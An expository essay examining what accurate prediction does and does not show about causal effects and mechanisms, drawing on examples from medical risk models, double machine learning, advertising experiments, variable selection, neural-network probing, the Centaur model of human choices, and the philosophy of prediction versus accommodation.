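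The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still judged them too risky to try on patients. They could have corrected the problem with asthma, but they worried that a network might contain similar patterns that nobody could see. Logistic regression also gave asthma a negative coefficient, but the researchers could change it to zero or make it positive.

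Caruana and colleagues later analysed 14,199 patients from the same project with a model that adds up a separate curve for each input and for a few pairs of inputs. A doctor could inspect each curve, and the model's AUC of 0.857 was slightly better than a random forest's 0.846. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients with lung disease or past chest pain had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

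Seeing such a pattern is useful, but someone still has to recognise it as a problem, and doctors may miss one that looks medically plausible. Correcting it also takes outside knowledge, because records of asthmatic patients in intensive care do not directly show how many would have died at home. Deleting asthma from the model may not be enough, because the data also include wheezing, which could act as a proxy for it.

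The correction will usually lower the score on held-out data. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that a model scores better on the test set if it predicts that asthma lowers risk. He adds that the uncorrected model would suit a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under their usual care.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

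If a hospital sent its asthmatic patients home and they died, the deaths would at least show that the predictions were wrong. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a worse case, in which acting on a model's predictions harms patients, yet the model's AUC stays the same or rises.

In one example, a hospital uses radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in patients with end-stage cancer, but wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour was growing, and reserves treatment for the patients expected to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, but their tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. So even if the model's predictions are accurate, the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients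 who were benefiting from it.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients have slow-growing tumours and that 70% of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of the 500 with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without it. When the hospital treated everybody, the model's AUC was 0.65. Under the new policy, patients with fast-growing tumours go untreated, and 100 fewer patients survive. The AUC rises to 0.75 because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened from 30 to 50 percentage points.

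A helpful policy can instead lower a model's AUC. Suppose the outcome in the earlier example of two equal groups, with risks of 10% and 30%, is a heart attack. If doctors treat the high-risk group and halve its risk, there will be 75 fewer heart attacks per 1,000 patients, but the AUC will fall from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might then withdraw the model.

Calibration does change in both examples. The radiotherapy model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts acting on it, the hospital has either changed no one's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A model that has improved care should therefore look miscalibrated afterwards. This complicates the usual advice to monitor a model and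 recalibrate it when its predictions no longer match outcomes.

The proofs cover a simple case with one yes-or-no input and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody. Real hospitals have usually treated some patients of each kind, so they can't use the proofs directly to judge whether a particular change in AUC is good. The proofs still show that accuracy after deployment is the wrong test of whether a model helps. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives randomly selected clinicians access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after the model's introduction provides weaker evidence, because other things may have changed at the same time.

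### Using prediction to estimate an effect

Prediction can still be very useful for estimating an effect, once the analyst has reasons to believe that the measured variables include all the confounders. Machine learning is good at adjusting for those variables, even when there are hundreds of them and the form of their relationship to the outcome is unknown. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) showed how to use it without badly biasing the estimate of the effect.

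Write W for the measured confounders and suppose that

Y = θX + g(W) + noise and X = m(W) + noise,

where θ is the effect of the treatment X, and g and m are unknown functions. An obvious approach is to estimate g with a random forest or a lasso, subtract it from Y, and regress the remainder on X. But these methods accept bias to reduce variance, so they miss part of g. The missed part remains in the outcome, and since W also affects the treatment, the regression wrongly credits some of it to X. In a simulation with random forests, Chernozhukov and colleagues found that this approach was badly biased.

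Their solution uses two predictions. Let ℓ(W) be the average outcome given W, which is θm(W) + g(W). Subtracting it from the equation for Y removes g:

Y − ℓ(W) = θ × [X − m(W)] + noise.

So the analyst predicts both the outcome and the treatment from W, and regresses the residuals of the outcome on the residuals of the treatment:

θ̂ = Σ (Xᵢ − m̂(Wᵢ)) × (Yᵢ − ℓ̂(Wᵢ)) / Σ (Xᵢ − m̂(Wᵢ))².

The remaining bias depends on products of errors in the two predictions, which are much smaller than the errors themselves. For example, typical errors of 0.05 in each prediction produce a bias of around 0.0025, well below the ordinary sampling error of about 0.01 for 10,000 observations.

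Overfitting would cause another bias. If the models had been fitted to patient i's own outcome, the residual for that patient would be too small. Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting the data into folds, as in cross-validation. The analyst calculates both residuals for each patient with models fitted to the other folds, then puts the residuals from all the folds into the formula for θ̂.

In the confounded world, an analyst who measured U would predict a dose of U and symptoms of 2U. The residuals are e₁ for the dose and −e₁ + e₂ for the symptoms, and regressing the symptom residuals on the dose residuals gives −1, the true effect. An analyst who had only the severity test would still predict both variables fairly well, with R² values of 0.64 for the dose and 0.71 for the symptoms, but would estimate the effect as 0.33, which has the wrong sign.

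The method therefore depends on unconfoundedness, the assumption that among people with the same W, the treatment is as good as random. Predictive accuracy cannot be used to test this assumption, because it concerns variables that are not in the data. W must also exclude colliders and variables on the causal path. The method also requires overlap, meaning that people with any given W could have received different treatments. Predicting the treatment from W very accurately is a bad sign, because if W determined the treatment exactly, every treatment residual would be zero and people with the same W would have no differences in treatment to compare.

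In *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) warn that the method can't replace careful reasoning about such assumptions. They also found that the choice of predictive model can greatly change the estimate. They re-examined a study of Amazon's MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to estimate how much faster workers take up a task when it pays more. Using twelve predictive models on the same data, they got estimates from −3.9 to 2.1.

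The three versions of boosted trees predicted far better than the rest, with an R² of at least 0.85 for the time to fill a task and about 0.74 for the pay. Their estimates were between −0.04 and −0.06, meaning that 1% more pay fills a task about 0.05% sooner. A researcher who accepts unconfoundedness has good reason to prefer these to a neural network's estimate of −3.9, because under that assumption a score on held-out data is evidence about the quality of a causal estimate.

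### Facebook's advertising experiments

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested these methods against the results of 663 experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook in the United States in 2019 and 2020. Facebook randomly assigned users in each experiment to a test group, who could see an advertisement, or a control group, who could not, so comparing the two groups gives a reliable estimate of the advertisement's effect.

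Gordon and colleagues then set the control groups aside, as if there had been no experiment. Typically, about 77% of the test group had seen the advertisement. Those users differ from the rest because people who visit Facebook more are also more active elsewhere online, and Facebook shows advertisements to people it expects to respond. Gordon and colleagues tried to correct for these differences with more than 5,000 variables on each user, including interests, past purchases and Facebook's predictions of their response.

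They applied double machine learning and propensity score matching, an older method that compares users with similar predicted chances of seeing the advertisement. The table gives the median lift, the percentage by which an advertisement raised the number of people taking an action.

| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
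| Middle steps, such as filling a shopping cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

An advertiser who relied on double machine learning would typically have overestimated the effect of advertisements on final actions by a factor of nearly five. The method's estimate differed significantly from the experimental one in 75% of 1,673 combinations of an experiment and an action. The method was still usually more accurate than a raw comparison of users who had and hadn't seen the advertisement.

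The models predicted reasonably well, with a median AUC of 0.76 for who would see the advertisement and 0.79 for who would take the action. But Gordon and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the AUC for the action and the accuracy of the estimated effect.

They think the errors come more from the data than from the models. An auction determines which advertisement each user sees, and Facebook doesn't keep all the information that goes into it. Their explanation is plausible, since the missing information helps identify likely buyers and most of the estimates were too high. But they also used one set of hyperparameters for all the experiments, so poor fits may have contributed. Advertising is a hard case because the platform chooses people partly for how they are likely to respond. The methods may do better where the reasons for a treatment are recorded, though this is hard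 to check without an experiment.

### What would justify a causal claim

Randomisation is the most direct justification for a causal interpretation. When a hospital sets doses by lottery, neither severity nor any confounder that nobody thought of can influence them. To find out whether HbA1c testing prevents readmissions, hospitals could test a random half of the patients they would not otherwise have tested. The result would be most reliable for patients like those in the trial, since distribution shift affects estimates of effects as well as predictions.

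Researchers who can't run an experiment may find a natural one, in which something close to chance has influenced the treatment. In the confounded world, the doctors' habits, e₁, are an example because they change the dose, are unrelated to severity, and affect symptoms only through the dose. Economists call such a variable an instrument. The covariance of e₁ is 0.25 with the dose and −0.25 with the symptoms, and dividing the second by the first gives −1, the true effect. Adding e₁ to the regression as an extra input produced an estimate of 2, and e₁ by itself would predict only about 6% of the variance in symptoms. Using it as an instrument relies on the assumption that habits are unrelated to everything else that affects symptoms, which would be false if doctors who prescribe more also attract sicker patients.

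Timing can provide a natural experiment too. Ahrens and colleagues re-examined how hospital admission affects what American households pay for medical care. They compared people admitted in one period with similar people who had not yet been admitted, and estimated that admission raised spending by roughly $2,500 to $3,300 in that period. The estimate assumes that, without the admissions, spending in the two groups would have changed by the same amount. They found no significant difference in the trends before admission, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

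The remaining option is to adjust for measured confounders, defend the claim that they are enough, and calculate how wrong the claim would have to be to change the conclusion. For a linear regression of Y on X with one omitted confounder U,

slope = effect of X + (effect of U on Y) × (slope of U on X).

In the confounded world, the drug's coefficient is −1 + 3 × 0.8 = 1.4, where the product 3 × 0.8 is the part due to confounding. An analyst who knows only the 1.4 can work out that confounding explains all of it if the product is 1.4, and that the drug is beneficial if the product is larger. The severity test gives a clue to the product's size. Adding the test reduced the coefficient from 1.4 to 0.33, and a better measure of severity might well take it below zero.

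Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to smoking in 1959. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and some critics suggested that a hidden trait caused both the smoking and the cancer. Cornfield's group showed that if smoking had no effect, such a trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had found a trait that came close to that ratio.

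## What accurate prediction shows about mechanism

Cornfield's group could argue that smoking causes lung cancer without knowing what smoke does to a cell. The size of a causal effect is a separate question from its mechanism, meaning the parts and processes that produce the outcome. Breiman thought prediction was a good guide to mechanisms, and wrote that higher accuracy "is associated with more reliable information about the underlying data mechanism". If he was right, anyone who wants to know how something works should start by building the best predictor they can.

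### Breiman's hepatitis patients

Breiman's best evidence came from data on deaths among hepatitis patients. A random forest had an error rate of 12.3% on patients left out of the fit, compared with 17.4% for logistic regression. To find out which of the 19 inputs the forest relied on, Breiman shuffled the values of one input at a time among the left-out patients and recorded how much the error rose. It rose most for inputs 12 and 17. A forest with only one of them had an error rate of 14.3%, and a forest with both did no better. The coefficients of the logistic regression pointed to inputs 7 and 11 instead. A regression on those two alone had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than the 20.6% from predicting that every patient survives.

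The forest also helped explain an older result. Persi Diaconis and Efron had repeated an earlier selection of important variables on 500 resamples of the patients. None of the four variables originally selected was chosen in more than 60% of the resamples, so they warned readers not to take the selection too seriously. Breiman found that inputs 12 and 17 are highly correlated. Once a procedure picks one, the other adds little, so each is often left out, even though a good model needs the information they share.

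Breiman refers to the inputs only by number. In the public data file, number 12 is ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, and number 17 is albumin, a protein that the liver makes. Ascites and low albumin are signs that a liver is already failing. A doctor can use them to tell which patients are in danger, but not to learn how hepatitis damages the liver.

Efron asked in what sense such variables were "important". Breiman replied that importance had no satisfactory theoretical definition yet. In practice, he called a variable important if predictions were less accurate without it, and a symptom can meet that definition as well as a cause. The hepatitis data therefore support a weaker claim, that a more accurate model is a better guide to which inputs carry information about the outcome. Even this may have more to do with overfitting than with the choice of method, because a logistic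 regression on input 12 alone had an error rate of 15.7%, lower than that of the regression on all 19 inputs.

### Many models, one error rate

Breiman's paper also describes the main difficulty for his claim, which is that many different models can predict about equally well. This is known as model multiplicity. Breiman called it the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear regression, and usually many of the resulting models have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations as an illustration. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another.

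Other methods have the same problem. Breiman could remove a random 2% or 3% of the training data and get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also fitted a small neural network 100 times to the same data from different starting values and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

In *Machine Learning: An Applied Econometric Approach* (2017), the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Jann Spiess divided data on American homes into ten random parts of about 5,000 homes each and fitted a lasso with the same penalty to each part to predict home values. The accuracy was about the same in every part, but the lasso kept different variables, and few patterns were stable across all ten. A researcher with only one part would have had a list of "determinants of house prices" and no indication that another sample would produce a different list.

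A model can predict accurately with the wrong coefficients when its inputs are correlated, because one input can replace another. Suppose that a home's value is 0.5 times its number of rooms plus 0.5 times its floor area plus noise with variance 1, and that both inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95. The true equation has an expected squared error of 1, and the best linear prediction from either input alone has an error of 1.024. An analyst who used only the number of rooms would lose almost no accuracy, but would get a coefficient of 0.975 for rooms, nearly double the true value.

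### Selecting for prediction and selecting for truth

A larger sample would eventually separate rooms from floor area. But a selection rule designed for prediction may keep choosing useless variables however large the sample is. In 1993 Jun Shao proved this for leave-one-out cross-validation in linear regression. In large samples, leave-one-out works much like Cp, which keeps an extra variable if it reduces the sum of squared errors by more than 2σ². A useless variable does so by chance in about 16% of samples, whether they contain a thousand observations or a million. With ten uncorrelated useless variables, the chance of keeping at least one is about 82%.

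Useless variables hardly hurt the predictions, because the harm from each one shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size. Shao showed that cross-validation finds the true variables if the share of data held out approaches 100% as the sample grows, while the training set also grows. An analyst who wanted accurate predictions would not fit models to such a small share of the data.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) imposes a heavier penalty. It keeps a variable only if the variable reduces the sum of squares by at least σ² × log n, which is 6.9σ² for 1,000 observations. A useless variable meets this threshold less than 1% of the time, but the BIC also drops variables with weak but real effects. If a true coefficient is two standard errors from zero, Cp keeps the variable 72% of the time and the BIC only 26%. Dropping the variable adds 4σ²/n of squared bias, while estimating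 its coefficient adds only σ²/n of variance, so the BIC's choice usually predicts worse.

In 2005 Yuhong Yang proved that any selection rule whose chance of finding the true variables approaches certainty as the sample grows must predict poorly in the worst case. Its worst-case prediction error, beyond the noise, exceeds the best achievable by a factor that increases without limit. An analyst therefore has to decide whether finding the true variables or predicting accurately matters more.

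The lasso also tends to keep certain useless variables however large the sample, a weakness that Peng Zhao and Bin Yu described in 2006. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both have positive effects on the outcome, and a useless variable x₃ equals 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ plus a little noise. Lowering the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ by 0.6 each and raising that of x₃ by 1 leaves the predictions nearly unchanged but reduces the sum of the coefficients by 0.2. This lowers the penalty, so the lasso tends to keep x₃.

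### The prediction-explanation fallacy

Del Giudice calls it the "prediction-explanation fallacy" to treat a model built for prediction as an explanation without considering the trade-offs made for accuracy. Most of his examples come from neuroscience. In one, Luo and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to tell men from women by the three-dimensional shape of their cortex, and it was 97% accurate. They concluded from its weights that male and female brains differ mainly in the frontal and limbic lobes. Only a few regions stood out, but the method had assumed from the start that the differences would be sparse.

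Classifiers can make similar predictions while relying on different features. In 2021 Carla Sanchis-Segura and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier to predict people's sex from the same measurements of brain volume. Accuracy was between 86% and 90%, or between 59% and 66% after a correction for total brain size. Before that correction, the classifiers largely agreed about individual people, and their estimated probabilities had an average correlation of 0.87. But the ranking of brain regions by how much they contributed differed widely between classifiers. The researchers took this as evidence against distinct male and female brain types.

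Del Giudice objects that the rankings would be expected to differ even if the sex differences were perfectly stable, because many regions contain the same information. Some of the instability may also have come from the second set of models that the researchers used to obtain the rankings. These models were fitted to the classifiers' outputs and, like the classifiers, were built for prediction. Del Giudice claims only that the rankings don't support the researchers' conclusion, not that it is false. The researchers acknowledged the problem in the published version of their paper and revised part of the analysis.

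He recommends fitting one model to predict and another to explain, and comparing them. Another approach is to examine all the models that predict nearly as well as the best one and report the range of each variable's importance across them. A variable that matters in every good model contains information that is hard to replace, but it still may not be a cause. Variables can also rank highly just because researchers measured them well. If two independent causes have equal effects but the measurements of one contain as much noise as signal, its coefficient will be half the other's.

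### Orbits without gravity

In most of these examples the true mechanism is unknown, so nobody can check how close a model came to it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied a case where the mechanism is known. They simulated planets moving around suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict each planet's next position. The network had 109 million parameters and was trained on ten million simulated sequences. Its R² on held-out solar systems was above 0.9999.

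Newton's law of gravitation makes the force between a planet and its sun proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network had learned this law, it should need only a few examples to start predicting forces. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it a little further on a new task) with 1% of the true forces in our solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly.

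They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for simple equations to find the law that best described the forces the model predicted. Five random samples of solar systems produced five different laws, all nonsensical. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When they gave a model the true masses and positions, the same program found Newton's law every time.

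Part of this failure may have been unavoidable. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's own orbit, so a list of positions contains little information about it. This doesn't explain why the law omits distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar result for the board game Othello. They trained networks on 20 million games, recorded as lists of moves, and about 90% of the next moves the networks ranked highest were legal. They then fine-tuned each network on small invented tasks whose answers depended only on the current board. A transformer that had learned the board should give the same answer for two games that led to the same position. The Othello-trained transformer did so 70% of the time, but one with no Othello training did so 71% of the time. The Othello-trained transformer was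 also worse at telling different positions apart. It tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, and its original task had only required it to distinguish boards by those moves.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network's design was partly to blame. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated them as unrelated symbols, so the network had to learn from data which intervals were neighbours. Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise to the positions during training, which made long predictions more stable. They also varied how many past positions a network could see. The table gives the R² of linear regressions that predict two sets of quantities from the network's internal activations.

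| Past positions visible | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse | Error of long predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | lower |

With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue it, as Johannes Kepler did before anyone had a theory of gravity. Fitting the whole path makes the network less sensitive to noise in any one position. The more accurate network therefore contained less precise information about force, which counts against Breiman's claim. An ellipse is the correct orbit for a single planet, but it would give the network no basis for predicting what happens when a second large body passes by.

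### Information that is present but unused

Liu and colleagues interpret the table as showing that one network computes forces and the other computes ellipses. But recovering a quantity from activations, which researchers call decoding or probing, shows only that the information is there. Over a short time step, a planet's acceleration is roughly proportional to

next position − 2 × current position + previous position.

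A network that stores its last two inputs and a good prediction of the next one contains enough information to calculate the approximate force, even if it never used force to make the prediction.

Decoding can mislead because a network's hidden units can carry information that doesn't affect its output. For example, let u and v be two unrelated inputs to a small network, let the hidden units be h₁ = u + v and h₂ = u − v, and let the output be h₁ + h₂ = 2u. A probe can recover v perfectly as (h₁ − h₂)/2, yet v has no influence on the output. Vafa and colleagues add that when many descriptions of a situation can be decoded from the same activations, a probe can't show which of them the network relies on.

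A probe may also have learned the answer by itself. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control task to check for this. They gave every word an arbitrary label, which the language model could not have learned, and trained the probe to predict those labels. When they probed a language model for parts of speech, a linear probe and a small neural-network probe were both about 97% accurate. On the arbitrary labels, the linear probe was about 71% accurate and the neural-network probe about 93%. The neural-network probe could therefore have reached most of its part-of-speech score by memorising words, so the linear probe's result is better evidence about the language model.

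Control tasks test whether the information comes from the network, but only an intervention can show whether the network uses it. Researchers can erase or change the information in the activations and see whether the output changes. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues erased grammatical properties from the language model BERT and measured how much its word predictions worsened. Because any erasure does some damage, they compared each one with the removal of the same amount of random information. They found that how easily a probe could decode a property did not indicate how much the model's predictions depended on it.

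Kenneth Li and colleagues had already intervened on an Othello network by changing its activations so that a probe would read a disc as the other player's colour. The network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which is good evidence that it used information about the board to choose moves. This doesn't contradict Vafa and colleagues, who tested whether networks would apply such information to new tasks.

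Several groups of neuroscientists have identified people's emotions from brain scans with better than chance accuracy, and one described its results as "discrete neural signatures of basic emotions". This requires the scans to differ between emotions, but the difference could come from a consequence of the emotion, such as a racing heart. Stimulating neurons directly provides stronger evidence of mechanism. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome stimulated monkeys' neurons that respond to a particular direction of motion, and the monkeys reported that direction more often, which showed that activity in those neurons influences the monkeys' judgements.

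Even a successful intervention on a network explains the network rather than the world, as Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) point out in *From Observation to Insight*. The model may happen to have learned something real. Researchers have found features in ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences, that correspond to known binding sites. But the patterns they found in a model of gene activity reflected which genes are active together, not which genes control which. Gene-activity models also did no better than simple baselines at predicting the effects of altering a gene.

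### Centaur and human choices

The dispute over what prediction shows about mechanism is sharpest in the study of the mind. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), by Marcel Binz and colleagues, introduced a model called Centaur. The team collected more than ten million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments and described every experiment in words. The experiments covered topics including risk-taking, learning from rewards and moral dilemmas, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. The team then fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1 to predict each person's next choice.

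Centaur predicted the choices of held-out participants better than existing cognitive models, which psychologists had designed for particular tasks. It also predicted well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure, and in new domains. After fine-tuning, its internal activations corresponded more closely to human brain activity. This is evidence that the activations and brain activity share information, but, like decoding, it doesn't show that Centaur and people process that information in the same way.

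Critics accept the predictions but object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls this a category error because Centaur does not propose any mechanism of thought. It adds that the same method could model data from any domain, including data that people did not generate, so its success with human choices does not depend on a theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to an unstated assumption of functionalism, the view that a mental process is defined by what it does and not by what carries it out. If matching outputs is the only test, a system that doesn't think could score as well as one that does.

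By itself, this last objection applies to any behavioural evidence, including the evidence for conventional cognitive models. It is stronger when critics can point to behaviour that ought to differ if the mechanism does. In 2025 Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall as many as 256 digits, whereas most people manage about seven. People's limited memory affects their choices in many tasks, so a model without that limit must produce some of the same choices in another way.

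Binz and colleagues make a more modest case than some critics suggest. They say a model that predicts behaviour in many settings is a first step towards a unified theory, and they expect it to be most useful for helping psychologists develop theories. Their model, Centaur, can help in this way without resembling a mind. But the paper's title also describes it as a model to "capture" human cognition, and accurate predictions alone don't justify that description.

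### Predicted and accommodated evidence

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about how much a successful prediction supports a theory. A theory predicts evidence that wasn't used to construct it and accommodates evidence it was built to fit. General relativity predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight, and astronomers confirmed the prediction in 1919. Many people feel the agreement would have counted for less if Einstein had adjusted the theory to match the measurement. Yet the theory and the measurement would have been the same either way, so it is hard to see why the order should matter.

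In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober imagine two scientists. Penny fits a curve to half the data and correctly predicts the other half, while Annie looks at all the data before choosing a curve that fits. They argue that if we know nothing else, we should trust Penny's curve more, because Annie may have chosen a complicated curve that fits the noise, but Penny couldn't have fitted noise in data she hadn't seen.

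If we learn that Annie guarded against overfitting, for instance by using AIC, this advantage disappears, and her curve may be the better one because she had twice as much data. On this account, prediction has no special power to confirm theories, but it is useful evidence that a scientist has not overfitted. A hold-out set provides the same evidence about a machine-learning model.

### Two hospitals and a prediction score

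Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) argue in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* that most successful outputs of machine-learning models are closer to accommodation than to prediction. They illustrate this with a network they trained from scratch to detect breast cancer in small images of lymph node tissue. They used images from one Dutch hospital, leaving out two of its ten slides, and repeated the training with five random seeds. The average AUC was 0.98 on the two slides left out and 0.94 on 34,904 images from a second Dutch hospital, which prepares and stains its tissue differently.

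In their view, training selects a model because it fits the patterns in its data, not because it fits the individual images. An image from the first hospital contains the same patterns as the training images, so they count a correct answer on it as pure accommodation, even if the network has never seen that image. An image from the second hospital shares the cancer patterns but not the staining patterns, so a correct answer on it is partly accommodation and partly prediction. If an image shared no patterns with the training data, a correct answer would be luck.

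To measure where an answer lies between these extremes, they define a prediction score:

S = (average distance to the k most similar training images) / √2.

S is based on the distances between the network's internal representations of the images, each scaled to length 1. It is 0 if the new image coincides with training images and 1 if it has nothing in common with them. With k = 10, the median S for correct answers at the second hospital was 0.11, and 90% were below 0.21. The median for wrong answers was 0.19. Among the correct answers, the network was also much less confident when S was high.

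They obtained similar scores for ESM-2, using 300 proteins that entered a database in 2026, about five years after the model's training data ended. They hid 15% of each sequence and had the model fill in the gaps. The median S for its 5,583 correct answers was 0.17. Most new proteins are related to known ones.

One objection is that the same argument might apply to general relativity. Einstein also knew a great deal about gravity beforehand, so perhaps his theory accommodated the bending of starlight too. Pizzochero and Ratti answer that Einstein relied on principles about gravity that did not come from fitting data, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. A neural network's built-in assumptions are generic, so almost everything it implies about a new case comes from its training data.

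This is a reasonable distinction, but the score is weaker evidence than it looks. A network that has learned to ignore staining will represent the second hospital's images much like the first's, so S will be low even if the staining differs. The score barely changed between hospitals. For correct answers, its median ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 at the first hospital and from 0.10 to 0.19 at the second, across the values of k tested. The AUCs show a clearer difference, since the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from 2% to 6%.

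Pizzochero and Ratti also use "accommodation" differently from Hitchcock and Sober. Hitchcock and Sober would call the answers on the two held-out slides predictions, because the slides' labels did not influence the fit. Those answers are evidence against overfitting, but they can't show whether the network relies on the cancer or on the first hospital's stains. Images from the second hospital can help determine that, and Pizzochero and Ratti agree that success on them should raise our confidence. They conclude that a model becomes trustworthy by remaining correct when conditions change, whatever we call its outputs. Their own network has been tried at only two hospitals in one country, so it doesn't yet justify much trust.

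### What prediction can do for a theory

Predictions are more useful for ruling out mechanisms than for identifying the right one. Kepler gave up a model of Mars with a circular orbit because it missed the observed positions by up to 8 minutes of arc, about a quarter of the Moon's width. Agreement with other observations could not have made up for that error. A failed prediction is less decisive when data are noisy, because the measurements may be wrong and a false model can predict better than the true one in a small sample. But a theory that keeps predicting less accurately than a rival on large sets of new data is missing something.

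A good predictor can also help to find what an explanation is missing. Binz and colleagues used one this way in an experiment where people chose between two products after seeing ratings from several experts, some more reliable than others. They asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to suggest how people were deciding. It proposed that people choose the product with more positive ratings and, if the counts are equal, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this into a formal model and looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the formal model did not. In many of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the either-or rule with a weighted average of the two rules. The new model predicted as well as Centaur, and a psychologist could read it and test it.

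Lastly, prediction can show how much a theory leaves unexplained. In 2022 Drew Fudenberg and colleagues proposed measuring a theory's completeness as

(E₀ − E_theory) / (E₀ − E_best),

where E₀ is the error of a simple baseline, E_theory the error of the theory and E_best the lowest error that any model can achieve with the same inputs. Suppose that guessing 50% for every choice has a Brier score of 0.25, a psychological theory 0.20 and the best machine-learning model 0.18. The theory is then 0.05/0.07, or 71%, complete. A psychologist with an error of 0.20 might otherwise have blamed all of it on the randomness of human behaviour, when some of it follows a pattern that the theory lacks.

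In practice, E_best is the lowest error anyone has reached so far, so a better model could lower the theory's percentage. Even a high percentage doesn't show that the theory has the right mechanism. Kepler's ellipses would be almost 100% complete for a single planet circling a sun, although they leave out gravity.
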